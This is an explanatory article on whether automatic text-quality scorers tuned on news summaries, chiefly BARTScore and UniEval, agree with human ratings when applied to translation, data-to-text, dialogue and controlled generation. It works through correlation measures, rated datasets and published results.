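# Do evaluation models tuned on summaries work on other text-generation tasks?

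## What is a summarisation-tuned scorer, and how is it tested against human judgement?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the field that studies programs that write text, such as translations, summaries or conversational replies. Developers of these programs need to know whether a new version writes better than the last one. Asking people is the most trustworthy way to find out, but raters cost money and take days, and a developer may want an answer after every small change. Most of the field therefore relies on automatic scorers, also called metrics, which are formulas or models that give a machine-written text a number for its quality. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them.

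A summarisation-tuned scorer is a pretrained language model (the base model) that its developers fine-tuned, or trained further, on summaries, on human ratings of summaries, or on summaries they had deliberately damaged. Researchers test a scorer by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts, which they call meta-evaluation. These texts are very often news summaries, and many scorers were also trained on news summaries.

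### The tasks

Five kinds of generation recur in the experiments:

- Summarisation shortens a document. From a news story about a council in West Berkshire, a system writes one sentence saying that the council will open an academy for mental health staff.
- Translation carries a text into another language: "le pamplemousse est mon fruit le plus aimé" becomes a sentence about a favourite grapefruit.
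- Dialogue generation produces the next turn of a conversation. One speaker doubts that the other can do 30 push-ups in a minute, and the system answers "Start your timer, here we go."
- Data-to-text generation puts a structured record into words. A record with a café's name, its district and the entry "kids allowed: no" becomes a sentence telling a caller not to bring children.
- Controlled generation writes freely under a constraint, for instance a sentence about a hotel that has to sound positive.

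### Kinds of scorer

The oldest scorers count shared words. ROUGE, the default in summarisation, measures how much of a human-written reference appears in the machine's text. BLEU, the usual choice in translation, measures the share of the machine's word sequences that appear in the reference. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) gives an example that shows the weakness of both. The reference translation is "The grapefruit is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved." One candidate changes only the first "loved" to "expensive", so it contains 13 of the reference's 14 words but gets the meaning wrong. Another candidate, "Grapefruit is my favorite fruit, but banana is her most beloved", gets the meaning right but contains only 9 of the 14.

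The problem is worse in dialogue, because a good reply may share nothing with the reference reply. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) joined the ten most common tokens in a dialogue dataset, mostly words like "the" and "that", and used the resulting string as every reply. It scored 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model on a word-overlap metric.

Embedding-based metrics give credit for words with similar meanings as well as exact matches. BERTScore, the best-known example, runs both texts through the language model BERT, which turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "favorite" gets some credit for matching "loved". BERTScore still compares the text with a reference, and Mehri and Eskenazi expect it to fail on dialogue for that reason.

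Likelihood scorers use a text-generating model to compute how probable the candidate is, word by word, given the source document or the reference. They treat a high probability as a sign of high quality. The most relevant one here is BARTScore.

Other scorers learn directly from labelled examples. A regressor such as BLEURT or COMET learns to predict the score a human rater would give. A classifier learns to separate good texts from bad ones, and its probability for "good" is used as the score. UniEval is a classifier trained on intact and damaged summaries.

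The newest kind is the LLM judge, a large language model that is given a task description, a definition of the quality to be graded and a scale, and returns a grade. Some developers fine-tune these judges, but many just prompt a commercial model. Yang and colleagues found that under 1% of papers before 2023 used LLM judges, compared with 46% of papers from 2025, when 43% used human raters. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, only 254 compared its grades with human ones.

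Scorers also differ in whether they need a human-written model answer. Reference-based scorers need one, while reference-free scorers need only the source or the conversation so far. ROUGE and BLEU have no trained parameters, so they can't be tuned on summaries. They mostly serve as the baseline that a tuned scorer has to beat.

### Why news summaries became the training ground

News sites publish articles with short summaries, which gives researchers ready-made training pairs. The CNN/DailyMail corpus pairs articles with bullet points written by people. Its creators built it for question answering, but others turned it into the standard training set for summarisation. For *Newsroom*, Grusky and colleagues (2018) gathered 1.3 million summaries from 38 publications. No comparable supply of human ratings exists for any task. In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*,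 Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) considered human rating at that scale too expensive, so they used published summaries as good examples and generated bad ones using rules.

However, published summaries are not especially good. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate CNN/DailyMail reference summaries and machine-written ones from 1 to 5. The references averaged 3.26 for coherence, while copying the first three sentences of the article averaged 4.16. Many references were bullet points joined together, and some contained links or teasers for other stories. A model fine-tuned on this corpus presumably learns the habits of two news outlets along with whatever it learns about quality.

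### The rated datasets

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from six sets of human ratings. Three are ratings of summaries, one of dialogue, and two of sentences generated from data.

| Dataset | Task | Texts with ratings | What people rated | Raters per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | summarisation | 1,600 (16 systems, 100 articles) | coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance | 3 experts and 5 crowd workers |
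| Newsroom | summarisation | 420 (7 systems, 60 articles) | informativeness, relevance, fluency, coherence | 3 crowd workers |
| REALSumm | summarisation | 2,500 (25 systems, 100 articles) | share of the reference's facts present | 4 crowd workers |
| Topical-Chat | dialogue | 360 (6 replies, 60 conversations) | understandable, natural, maintains context, interesting, uses knowledge, overall quality | 3 dialogue researchers |
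| SFRES | data-to-text, restaurants | 1,181 | informativeness, naturalness, quality | 3 crowd workers |
| SFHOT | data-to-text, hotels | 875 | informativeness, naturalness, quality | 3 crowd workers |

SummEval's four dimensions have become standard. Coherence is whether the sentences build into a whole, consistency is whether the source supports every statement, fluency is the quality of individual sentences, and relevance is how well the summary selects important content. The ratings depend heavily on who gave them. Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the experts' scores and the crowd workers' scores. The experts also agreed poorly with each other at first (0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but reached 0.71 after a second round in which they revisited their disagreements.

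The same word can also mean different things in two datasets. In Newsroom, relevance means whether the details in the summary are consistent with the article, which SummEval calls consistency. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) renames two of SummEval's dimensions, calling relevance "informativeness" and consistency "factuality".

For REALSumm, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, split each reference summary into about ten short facts, such as "Bayern Munich beat Porto". Crowd workers then marked which facts they could infer from the machine's summary. The resulting scores measure content but not style.

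The Topical-Chat ratings come from Mehri and Eskenazi, who used dialogue researchers as raters because the instructions were too long for crowd workers. For SFRES and SFHOT, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, collected about 5,000 human-written utterances about San Francisco venues for each of the two domains. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) later added ratings of machine output in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*. Across these two sets and a smaller one, raters judged 79% of outputs good for informativeness and at most 7% bad on any quality. This affects how to read the transfer results, because when nearly all texts are good, a scorer has little variation to track and its correlation with human ratings will tend to be low, whatever data it was trained on.

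### Measuring agreement

Three coefficients express how well a scorer's numbers follow human ratings. All run from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to +1.

Pearson's r measures how close the relation is to a straight line. For scorer values x and human values y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Spearman's ρ is the same formula with ranks in place of the values. Kendall's τ looks at pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the scorer and the people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With n texts,

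τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose people rank five texts from A (best) to E (worst), and a scorer produces the same ranking except that it swaps B and C. Of the ten pairs of texts, nine are concordant and one is discordant, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. For Spearman, the human ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the scorer's are 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The products of the deviations from the mean rank add up to 9, and each set of squared deviations adds up to 10, so ρ is 9/10 = 0.9. Identical rankings would give 1 on both coefficients, so the swap lowers τ by 0.2 and ρ by 0.1.

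Pearson correlation (r) uses the actual scores. If people gave the five texts 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the scorer gave them 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, r is 0.92. Raising the scorer's score for text A from 0.9 to 3.0 lowers r to 0.78, even though the order of the texts stays the same.

How scores are grouped before they are correlated matters at least as much as the choice of coefficient. At system level, researchers average each system's scores, so SummEval yields just 16 pairs of numbers, one per system, and the correlation shows whether the scorer can rank systems. At segment level, they correlate the scores of single texts. Some do this article by article, comparing the 16 summaries of each article and averaging the 100 results, while others pool all 1,600 summaries. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried twelve combinations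 of grouping and coefficient on 32 scorers. On SummEval, no two combinations ranked the scorers identically, and changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient. Pooling all texts and using Pearson gave the most stable rankings across the six datasets.

A scorer's agreement with people can differ greatly between whole systems and single outputs. USR, the dialogue scorer that Mehri and Eskenazi built, ranked the handful of systems tested on Topical-Chat in the same order as people did, a Spearman correlation of 1.0, but its correlation for single replies was only 0.42. For rough comparison, pairs of human raters correlated at 0.72 on the overall quality of the same replies. Novikova and colleagues likewise found their metrics usable for comparing systems but unreliable for single sentences, although Bhandari and colleagues found the reverse for summaries made of copied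 sentences.

This problem also affects comparisons across tasks. Zhong and colleagues report summary-level Spearman and Kendall correlations for summarisation, but turn-level Pearson and Spearman correlations for dialogue, so a higher figure on dialogue would not by itself mean that a scorer works better there. It is safer to compare a scorer with others on the same dataset, using the same coefficient and grouping.

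### What changes when a scorer moves

"Another task" can refer to four different changes. Task shift is a change in the kind of text generation, as when a scorer tuned on summaries grades replies in a conversation. Domain shift is a change of subject matter, such as from summaries of news to summaries of scientific articles. Dimension shift is a change in the quality being graded, as when a scorer trained to detect unsupported statements has to grade coherence. Format shift is a change in how the judgement is posed, as when a scorer trained to grade one text at a time has to choose between two.

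Real experiments usually change several things at the same time, including the type of text, the subject and the quality being rated. Moving a scorer from SummEval to SFHOT, for example, replaces summaries with data descriptions, news with hotels, and relevance with naturalness. If agreement with human judgement falls, we can't tell from that drop alone which change was responsible.

A scorer's agreement with human judgement can fall even when the task stays the same. MoverScore, a relative of BERTScore, was among the best scorers on summaries from the 2008 and 2009 evaluation campaigns. When Bhandari and colleagues tested it on newer systems' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, its system-level correlation with human judgement was only about 0.1 for systems that copy sentences, and plain ROUGE did better.

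Correlation with human ratings also doesn't show what a scorer is measuring. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. In SummEval, for example, Fabbri and colleagues included a simple statistic called density, which reflects the length of the passages a summary copies from its article. At system level, density had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with the experts' ratings of consistency, higher than most of the real scorers. Density doesn't check facts, but it correlates with consistency because most of these systems copied heavily, and a copied sentence is rarely false. A shortcut is a surface feature like this, which goes along with quality in one dataset but may not in the next. A scorer that had learned only density would look like a decent consistency checker on SummEval, but there would be little reason to trust it on dialogue.

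Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores for different qualities can be told apart. If a scorer's fluency and coherence scores always rise and fall together, they are effectively measuring the same thing. Human ratings can overlap too. In Novikova and colleagues' data, human ratings of naturalness and quality correlate at 0.81. Researchers often don't specify which quality they want to measure. In a sample of 50 papers that Yang and colleagues read by hand, at most 36% of the mentions of a metric stated what it was supposed to measure.

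The experiments therefore test whether a scorer's agreement with human judges on summaries is a good reason to trust it on other tasks. It may be, because grammatical English is much the same in a summary and in a hotel description, and the base model was trained on far more than news before it was fine-tuned. Sai and colleagues are pessimistic because they think the criteria differ too much between tasks for any single metric to serve them all. A translation has to keep everything in its source, while a summary has to drop most of it, and a good reply may repeat nothing from the conversation. If they are right, a scorer tuned on summaries might grade the fluency of a hotel description well but fail to detect that the price is missing.

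## What happens when a model trained to write summaries scores other texts?

BARTScore is the best-documented case, because Yuan and colleagues tested it with and without summary tuning on summaries, translation and data-to-text. The underlying model, BART, is a text generator pretrained to reconstruct damaged passages. BARTScore gives a text a high score if BART assigns it a high probability.

### How BARTScore works

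A model like BART writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens written so far. When BART is used as a scorer, the text already exists, so the program only looks up the probability of each token that the text contains. For an input x, a scored text y with m tokens, and model parameters θ,

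BARTScore = Σ ωₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, θ), summed over t = 1 to m.

The weight ωₜ could make some tokens count more than others. Yuan and colleagues tried leaving out very common words and giving rare words more weight, but nothing beat equal weights. Their released code, *bart_score.py*, divides the sum by the number of tokens, so the score is the average log-probability per token. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

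Suppose the reference description of a café is "It is cheap and bans children", and a system writes "Children are not welcome". With the reference as input, the model might give the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 (these numbers are invented). The natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22, −0.92 and −0.69, and their average is −0.63. For "Children are very welcome", the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.6, and the average logarithm falls to −1.33 because "very" is so improbable.

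"Children are not welcome" also leaves out the price, but this calculation misses the omission because each word in the sentence is plausible. Swapping the two texts can reveal it. With the system's sentence as input, the six words of the reference might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.01, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. "Cheap" gets only 0.01 because the input doesn't mention price, and the average log probability falls to −1.51. If the system had mentioned the low price and "cheap" had a probability of 0.5, the average would be −0.86.

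Yuan and colleagues use four directions of scoring:

- Source to output measures how probable the output is given the source document. They use it for coherence, fluency and factual correctness in summaries.
- Reference to output is the first calculation in the example. It penalises content that the reference doesn't support.
- Output to reference is the second calculation. It penalises omissions, so they use it for REALSumm's ratings of content.
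- Both averages the two reference-based scores, which gives −1.07 for "Children are not welcome". They use it for translation and data-to-text.

When BARTScore grades a translation or a hotel description, it compares one English text with another. It is not given the foreign sentence or the data record. This comparison is closer to recognising a paraphrase than to translating or reading a table, so these tasks are less of a move away from summaries than you might expect from their names.

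### Agreement before and after tuning

Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of the model. The first is plain BART. The second is BART fine-tuned to write CNN/DailyMail summaries, which was already available for download. The third is the second model trained further on 30,000 paraphrase pairs from ParaBank2. This extra training took less than an hour on two graphics cards. None of the three was trained on human ratings.

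The released BARTScore code also uses the summary-tuned version by default, so anyone who doesn't change that setting is using it, whatever kind of text they are grading.

| Test | Measure | Plain BART | Tuned on summaries | Then on paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into English, 7 languages | Kendall | 0.281 | 0.317 | 0.331 |
| Data-to-text, 3 datasets | Spearman | 0.190 | 0.228 | 0.242 |
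| Rank19, factuality | accuracy | 0.684 | 0.836 | 0.788 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail, factuality | Pearson | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.680 |
| QAGS, XSum, factuality | Pearson | 0.009 | 0.184 | 0.074 |
| SummEval, coherence | Spearman | 0.322 | 0.448 | 0.424 |
| SummEval, consistency | Spearman | 0.311 | 0.382 | 0.401 |
| SummEval, fluency | Spearman | 0.248 | 0.356 | 0.378 |
| SummEval, relevance | Spearman | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.313 |
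| Newsroom, coherence | Spearman | 0.679 | 0.653 | 0.657 |
| Newsroom, fluency | Spearman | 0.670 | 0.640 | 0.652 |
| Newsroom, informativeness | Spearman | 0.646 | 0.616 | 0.614 |
| Newsroom, relevance | Spearman | 0.604 | 0.567 | 0.562 |

In these tests, tuning BART on news summaries improved agreement on both of the other tasks. It helped on all seven language pairs, with gains from 0.024 (Kazakh) to 0.062 (Lithuanian), and on all three data-to-text sets: SFRES, SFHOT and BAGEL, another collection of restaurant descriptions.

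The gains are small, though. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.281 means the scorer puts about 64 of every 100 pairs of translations in the same order as people do, and 0.317 means about 66. BERTScore, which isn't tuned on summaries, also reached 0.317, and COMET, which is trained on human ratings of translations, reached 0.339. On data-to-text, a Spearman correlation of 0.228 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the human rankings. The correlation is low partly because raters called most of these descriptions good, but a developer still couldn't rely on such a scorer to judge a single description.

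Agreement fell on all four dimensions for Newsroom, which is odd because Newsroom consists of news summaries. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the dataset covers only seven systems, which differ clearly in quality, and plain BART already does well on it. That would explain why tuning didn't help, but it doesn't really explain a loss on every dimension. The drop may be noise, since the losses are small (0.026 to 0.037), the ratings cover only 420 summaries, and the reported significance tests don't address it. The model may also have picked up the style of CNN and Daily Mail highlights, which suits summaries from other publications less well.

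Paraphrase tuning had mixed effects. Rank19 contains 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and the scorer has to rate the correct one higher. The summary-tuned model did so 83.6% of the time, almost the same as people (83.9%), but paraphrase tuning lowered this to 78.8%. Yuan and colleagues consider the drop reasonable, since a summary isn't a paraphrase of its document. The same reasoning fits the gains on translation and data-to-text, where a good output should say the same thing as the reference. However, it doesn't fit the SummEval result, because agreement on consistency rose slightly after paraphrase tuning even though the model was comparing summaries with whole articles.

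### What did tuning on summaries teach the model?

These experiments don't show whether the gains came from summaries specifically. Yuan and colleagues never tuned plain BART on the same amount of other material, such as questions with answers. Plain BART learned to reproduce its input with the damage repaired, so practice at writing almost anything that differs from the input might have helped. The paraphrase-tuned version doesn't isolate the effect of summaries either, because it started from the summary-tuned model, and no version was tuned on paraphrases alone.

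An appendix to the same paper offers a clue. Yuan and colleagues also tried two other text generators, PEGASUS and T5, on the translation data. Averaged over the seven language pairs, the results are:

| Model | Before summary tuning | After summary tuning | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEGASUS-large | 0.225 | 0.310 | 0.085 |
| BART | 0.281 | 0.317 | 0.036 |
| T5-base | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.005 |

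The models perform very differently before summary tuning and similarly after it. T5, which barely improved, had already been trained on a mixture of tasks during pretraining, including translation and CNN/DailyMail summaries. PEGASUS, which improved most, had been pretrained to fill in whole missing sentences, which is unlike restating a text. This pattern suggests that summary tuning mainly teaches a general skill, writing a text that matches the meaning of another, and adds little when a model already has that skill, though three models are too few to prove it.

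Yuan and colleagues raised agreement without any training by adding a short phrase, such as "in other words", between the two texts. Averaging the scores over 34 such phrases raised the data-to-text result from 0.242 to 0.270, a gain of 0.028, compared with 0.038 from tuning on a large corpus of summaries. On German-English translation, the phrase "such as" added 0.033. Since added phrases achieved most of the gain from tuning on data-to-text, part of the benefit of tuning may just be that it teaches the model how the output should relate to the input.

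The model also learns biases from its training corpus. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) compared BARTScore versions tuned on different summaries and found that most gave higher scores to longer summaries. Versions tuned on XSum, a news corpus with one-sentence summaries, scored shorter ones higher instead. Such a length bias would presumably carry over to a new task. The bias was weaker when the scorer compared the output with a reference, which may be why it did no visible harm on translation and data-to-text.

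### Copied, shortened and repeated text

Yuan and colleagues also looked for bias by ranking 24 summarisation systems from REALSumm twice, once by human ratings and once by the summary-tuned BARTScore. Ten of the systems copy sentences from the article (extractive) and 14 write their own (abstractive). BARTScore was much worse at telling the extractive systems apart from one another. They expected this to matter less as more developers moved to abstractive systems. That is reasonable for summarisation, but it doesn't help someone grading another task where outputs reuse much of the input.

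Correlations can hide failures of this kind if the test data contain few examples of them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, therefore damaged human-written translations and summaries on purpose and checked whether the scores fell. They tested both the summary-tuned and the paraphrase-tuned BARTScore, and found several kinds of damage that it can miss:

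- Cutting off the end of a text didn't reliably lower the score, except in the output-to-reference direction.
- Replacing the output with a copy of the source could escape a penalty in every direction except reference to output.
- Repetition fooled all directions, probably because a phrase is easy to predict once it has already appeared.

The first failure is the same as in the café example, but on a larger scale. It also affected the average of the two reference-based directions, which Yuan and colleagues use for data-to-text, so adding the reverse direction doesn't guarantee that the scorer will detect a missing price.

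Likelihood scorers also give higher scores to text from their own base model. He et al. fine-tuned BART and T5 models on CNN/DailyMail, had each write summaries, and then had each score all the summaries. BART-large gave its own summaries an average score of −0.278 and T5-base's −0.389, while T5-base gave its own −0.226 and BART-large's −0.344. Each model ranked its own summaries higher, so at least one of the rankings must be wrong. The bias was weaker in the paraphrase-tuned version, which compares summaries with references.

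This may help explain the very low XSum figures in the first table. QAGS is a set of summaries that people checked for factual errors, and its XSum half came from a BART model. Plain BART's scores had a correlation of 0.661 with human judgments on the CNN/DailyMail half but 0.009 on the XSum half, so the gap existed before any summary tuning. A BART scorer may well assign high probability to BART's own mistakes, although the XSum summaries also differ in style.

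### Reruns in 2025 and 2026

According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), developers usually validate a new scorer on one specific task, and later studies often find inconsistent agreement with people or none at all. But BARTScore has held up fairly well on its original tests. When Lai, Shen and colleagues reran the summary-tuned version in *DiffScore* (2026), it was again almost level with BERTScore on translation (averages of 0.342 and 0.343) and again ahead on data-to-text (0.240 and 0.207). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2021 ones. On German-English, BARTScore went from 0.190 to 0.318 and BERTScore from 0.190 to 0.315, so the two teams probably calculated agreement differently.

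The rerun also covers naturalness, which the 2021 data-to-text tests left out. BARTScore agreed with people slightly better on naturalness than on informativeness in all three datasets, for instance 0.270 against 0.201 on SFRES. This would make sense if judging good English carries over to other tasks more easily than checking content, but the difference on BAGEL is tiny (0.271 against 0.262).

Lai and colleagues' own scorer provides a second test of summary tuning. It uses LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion parameters that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. The scorer hides random parts of a text and measures how well the model can restore them. After fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, its results rose from 0.345 to 0.356 on translation, from 0.245 to 0.310 on data-to-text, and from 0.528 to 0.544 on average across the summarisation tests. The largest gain was on data-to-text,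 a task that wasn't in the tuning data. On Newsroom, three of the four dimensions improved slightly, so the drop that Yuan and colleagues saw there didn't fully recur.

However, fine-tuning wasn't the only difference between the two scorers. The untuned scorer used a prompt and a version of LLaDA that its developers had trained to follow instructions, whereas the tuned scorer started from the base version and used no prompt. This may account for some of the difference in results. Lai and colleagues also tried a weaker model, Dream, whose scores were close to random before fine-tuning and roughly as good as BARTScore's on translation afterwards. Fine-tuning on generation seems to matter a great deal for a model that starts out that badly, but here too there is no comparison with tuning on other material.

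Results are more mixed on texts that differ more from those in the original tests. *FactSim* (2026) reports that source-to-output BARTScore, with its summary-tuned model, agreed best with people in most categories on summaries of opinions, where the subject matter is different but the task is still summarisation. *OpeNLGauge* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) lists results on 1,056 stories that people rated for six qualities, such as coherence, empathy and surprise. BARTScore's average Spearman correlation was 0.268, below BERTScore (0.381) and even ROUGE-1 (0.391). The gap to ROUGE-1 was widest for complexity (0.294 against 0.503). Longer stories probably seem more complex to readers, and BARTScore averages over tokens, which discards most of the information about length. There is no matching result for plain BART, so the low score may be due to the likelihood method itself rather than the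 summary tuning.

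## Does a scorer taught to recognise good summaries work on dialogue and data descriptions?

BARTScore learns only to write summaries, so its training contains no bad texts. Zhong and colleagues trained their scorer, UniEval, to tell intact summaries from damaged ones. They made separate versions (checkpoints) for summaries and for dialogue. Researchers who report a result for "UniEval" don't always say which version they used, though the choice affects what their results mean.

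### How UniEval scores a text

UniEval turns each dimension into a yes/no question. It gives a T5 model the question, the text, and whatever the text has to be compared with. For coherence, the question is "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and the input includes the article. T5 assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the score uses only two of them:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

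If, for example, T5 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.2 and all other tokens the remaining 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. For fluency and consistency, UniEval scores each sentence of the summary separately and averages the results. Only the relevance question needs a human-written reference summary.

Because the question names the quality, a user can reword it to ask about a new quality or kind of text without retraining the scorer, but this doesn't guarantee that the answers will be good.

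### Damaged summaries and other training data

Zhong and colleagues damaged CNN/DailyMail reference summaries using a different rule for each dimension:

- Coherence: replace one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary.
- Consistency: swap a word for its opposite, change a number or a name, or cut out part of a sentence.
- Fluency: repeat, delete or shuffle a short run of words. One damaged summary contains the phrase "at Cheltenham College at Cheltenham College".
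- Relevance: replace several sentences instead of one.

Each dimension has 30,000 examples, half of them intact. T5 learns the dimensions one after another, with some of the earlier examples mixed back in. Training on all four at once gave a lower average Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval (0.443) than training on them in sequence (0.474).

Some of UniEval's training labels are wrong. Zhong and colleagues point out that deleting an unimportant phrase can leave a fluent sentence that is still labelled as a bad example. Some incoherent summaries must also be labelled as coherent, because UniEval's training treats all CNN/DailyMail reference summaries as coherent, and the experts in SummEval gave such summaries rather low marks for coherence.

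Before it gets any damaged summaries, T5 goes through an intermediate stage of 185,523 yes/no questions taken or adapted from existing material:

| Kind of question | Examples | What the model has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 85,801 | whether one text follows from another or means the same |
| News openings | 60,000 | whether a sentence is the first sentence of an article |
| Question answering | 30,128 | the answer to a general yes/no question |
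| Acceptability | 9,594 | whether a sentence is fluent and grammatical |

This stage raised the SummEval average from 0.422 to 0.474. The news openings come from CNN/DailyMail, so the model trains on a lot of similar news before summary training starts.

### The test on data descriptions

Zhong and colleagues tried the summary version on SFRES and SFHOT, the restaurant and hotel descriptions, without further training. For naturalness they asked "Is this a fluent utterance?", and for informativeness "Is this sentence informative according to the reference?" They also tested the model after the intermediate stage, before any training on damaged summaries. *DecompEval* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2023) later added the dialogue version. All figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

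| Scorer | SFRES naturalness | SFRES informativeness | SFHOT naturalness | SFHOT informativeness | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | 0.219 | 0.156 | 0.178 | 0.135 | 0.172 |
| BARTScore, tuned on summaries | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.288 | 0.235 | 0.263 |
| UniEval, intermediate stage only | 0.348 | 0.180 | 0.310 | 0.181 | 0.255 |
| UniEval, summary version | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.282 |
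| UniEval, dialogue version | 0.291 | 0.194 | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.243 |

The version trained on summaries had the highest average correlation, but most of it was there before summary training, which added only 0.027. All of that gain came from informativeness, where the correlation rose by 0.045 on SFRES and 0.068 on SFHOT. For naturalness, it fell by 0.015 on SFRES and rose by 0.010 on SFHOT. With around 1,000 texts in each set, these correlations have a sampling error of about 0.03, so the changes in naturalness are probably noise.

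The unevenness makes sense given the model's earlier training. The acceptability questions in the intermediate stage are almost the same as the naturalness question, so the model had less left to learn. The informativeness question resembles the relevance question from summary training, because T5 must compare a text with a human-written reference in both.

The dialogue version helps to separate the effect of summaries from the effect of training on any damaged text, which the BARTScore experiments couldn't do. It has the same base model, intermediate stage and number of examples per dimension as the summary version, but it performed slightly worse than the intermediate model. So more training to spot bad text doesn't automatically help, and summaries seem to have contributed something specific. My guess is that it was the comparison with a reference, since none of the four dialogue dimensions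 involves one. However, the two versions differ in both their texts and their questions, so this isn't a clean test.

Ke and colleagues also report an average of 0.172 for plain BART on the same data. Tuning on summaries therefore raised BARTScore's average by about 0.09, more than three times UniEval's gain. This fits the pattern among BART, PEGASUS and T5 in the translation tests, where tuning on summaries added little to a model that had already been trained on related tasks.

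None of these correlations is high, and much larger models didn't do better at the time. In *X-Eval*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to grade the same descriptions using a method called G-Eval, and its correlation averaged 0.269. It did slightly better than UniEval on naturalness and worse on informativeness.

Many people may be relying on this result. The summary version, *unieval-sum*, was downloaded about 103,000 times in one month from Hugging Face, where its page describes it as transferable to data-to-text.

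### The test on dialogue

Zhong and colleagues did not test the summary version on dialogue because they had trained a separate version for it. Ke and colleagues later tested the summary version on dialogue and the dialogue version on summaries. They compared both versions against their own scorer, DecompEval, which prompts FLAN-T5 with a yes/no question about each sentence and then about the whole text. FLAN-T5 is a T5 model trained to follow instructions on about 1,800 tasks, and DecompEval adds no training on evaluation.

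| Dataset | UniEval, summary version | UniEval, dialogue version | DecompEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | 0.474 | 0.305 | 0.359 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.315 | 0.577 | 0.499 |
| SFRES | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.293 |
| SFHOT | 0.285 | 0.244 | 0.309 |

Each version did well on its own task and much worse on the other. On Topical-Chat, the summary version scored 0.315, little more than half the dialogue version's score. BERTScore averages 0.273 there, and METEOR, an old word-overlap metric that also matches synonyms, averages 0.331. A developer who used the summary version to grade replies would have done about as well with METEOR, if reference replies were available.

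DecompEval does much better than UniEval on dialogue (0.499), but it uses a FLAN-T5 with 3 billion parameters, several times the size of UniEval's T5. With a FLAN-T5 of about the same size as UniEval, its average drops to 0.324. At that size, DecompEval agreed with people on dialogue about as well as UniEval did, even though it had no evaluation training and UniEval was trained on damaged summaries.

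We can't tell whether summary training hurt the model's performance on dialogue, because there is no matching Topical-Chat result for the intermediate model that the summary version started from. The intermediate model is available on Hugging Face as *unieval-intermediate*, so the comparison would be easy to run.

UniEval's dialogue version may not work on every kind of dialogue. Liu and colleagues tested UniEval on FED, a set of conversations that people rated both as a whole and reply by reply. Its average Spearman correlation with those ratings was 0.215 for single replies and 0.030 for whole conversations, while GPT-4 reached 0.455 and 0.573. Liu and colleagues suspect that UniEval had overfitted to single turns, which suggests that they used the dialogue version. If so, moving from single replies to whole conversations was enough to remove almost all of its agreement with people.

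### The test on controlled generation

Ni’mah, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis*, set out to measure how agreement changes as the test data move away from the data a scorer's developers used. They sorted the datasets into three groups:

- In-domain data are the test sets from UniEval's own paper, which come from SummEval and Topical-Chat.
- Semantic-shift data belong to the same tasks but come from the original releases of those two datasets, from Newsroom, and from Persona-Chat, where each speaker has an assigned personality.
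- Domain-shift data come from a different task where people rate some of the same qualities. For UniEval this was controlled generation.

UniEval's average correlation with human judgements was 0.445 on in-domain data, 0.257 under semantic shift and 0.006 under domain shift. By task, it averaged 0.341 on summarisation, 0.298 on dialogue and 0.006 on controlled generation.

For the second set of figures, Ni'mah and colleagues used the summary version of the scorer on summaries and controlled generation, and the dialogue version on dialogue. The 0.298 for dialogue therefore does not show that a summary-tuned scorer works nearly as well on dialogue as on summaries. Only the 0.006, for controlled generation, comes from using the summary version on another task.

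The drop under semantic shift is also hard to interpret. Ni'mah and colleagues list 1,080 samples for the original Topical-Chat ratings and 1,260 for Newsroom, exactly three times the number of texts in each. Both datasets had three raters per text, so each sample is probably a single rating. One person's rating is noisier than an average of three, which alone would lower the correlation even if the texts were identical.

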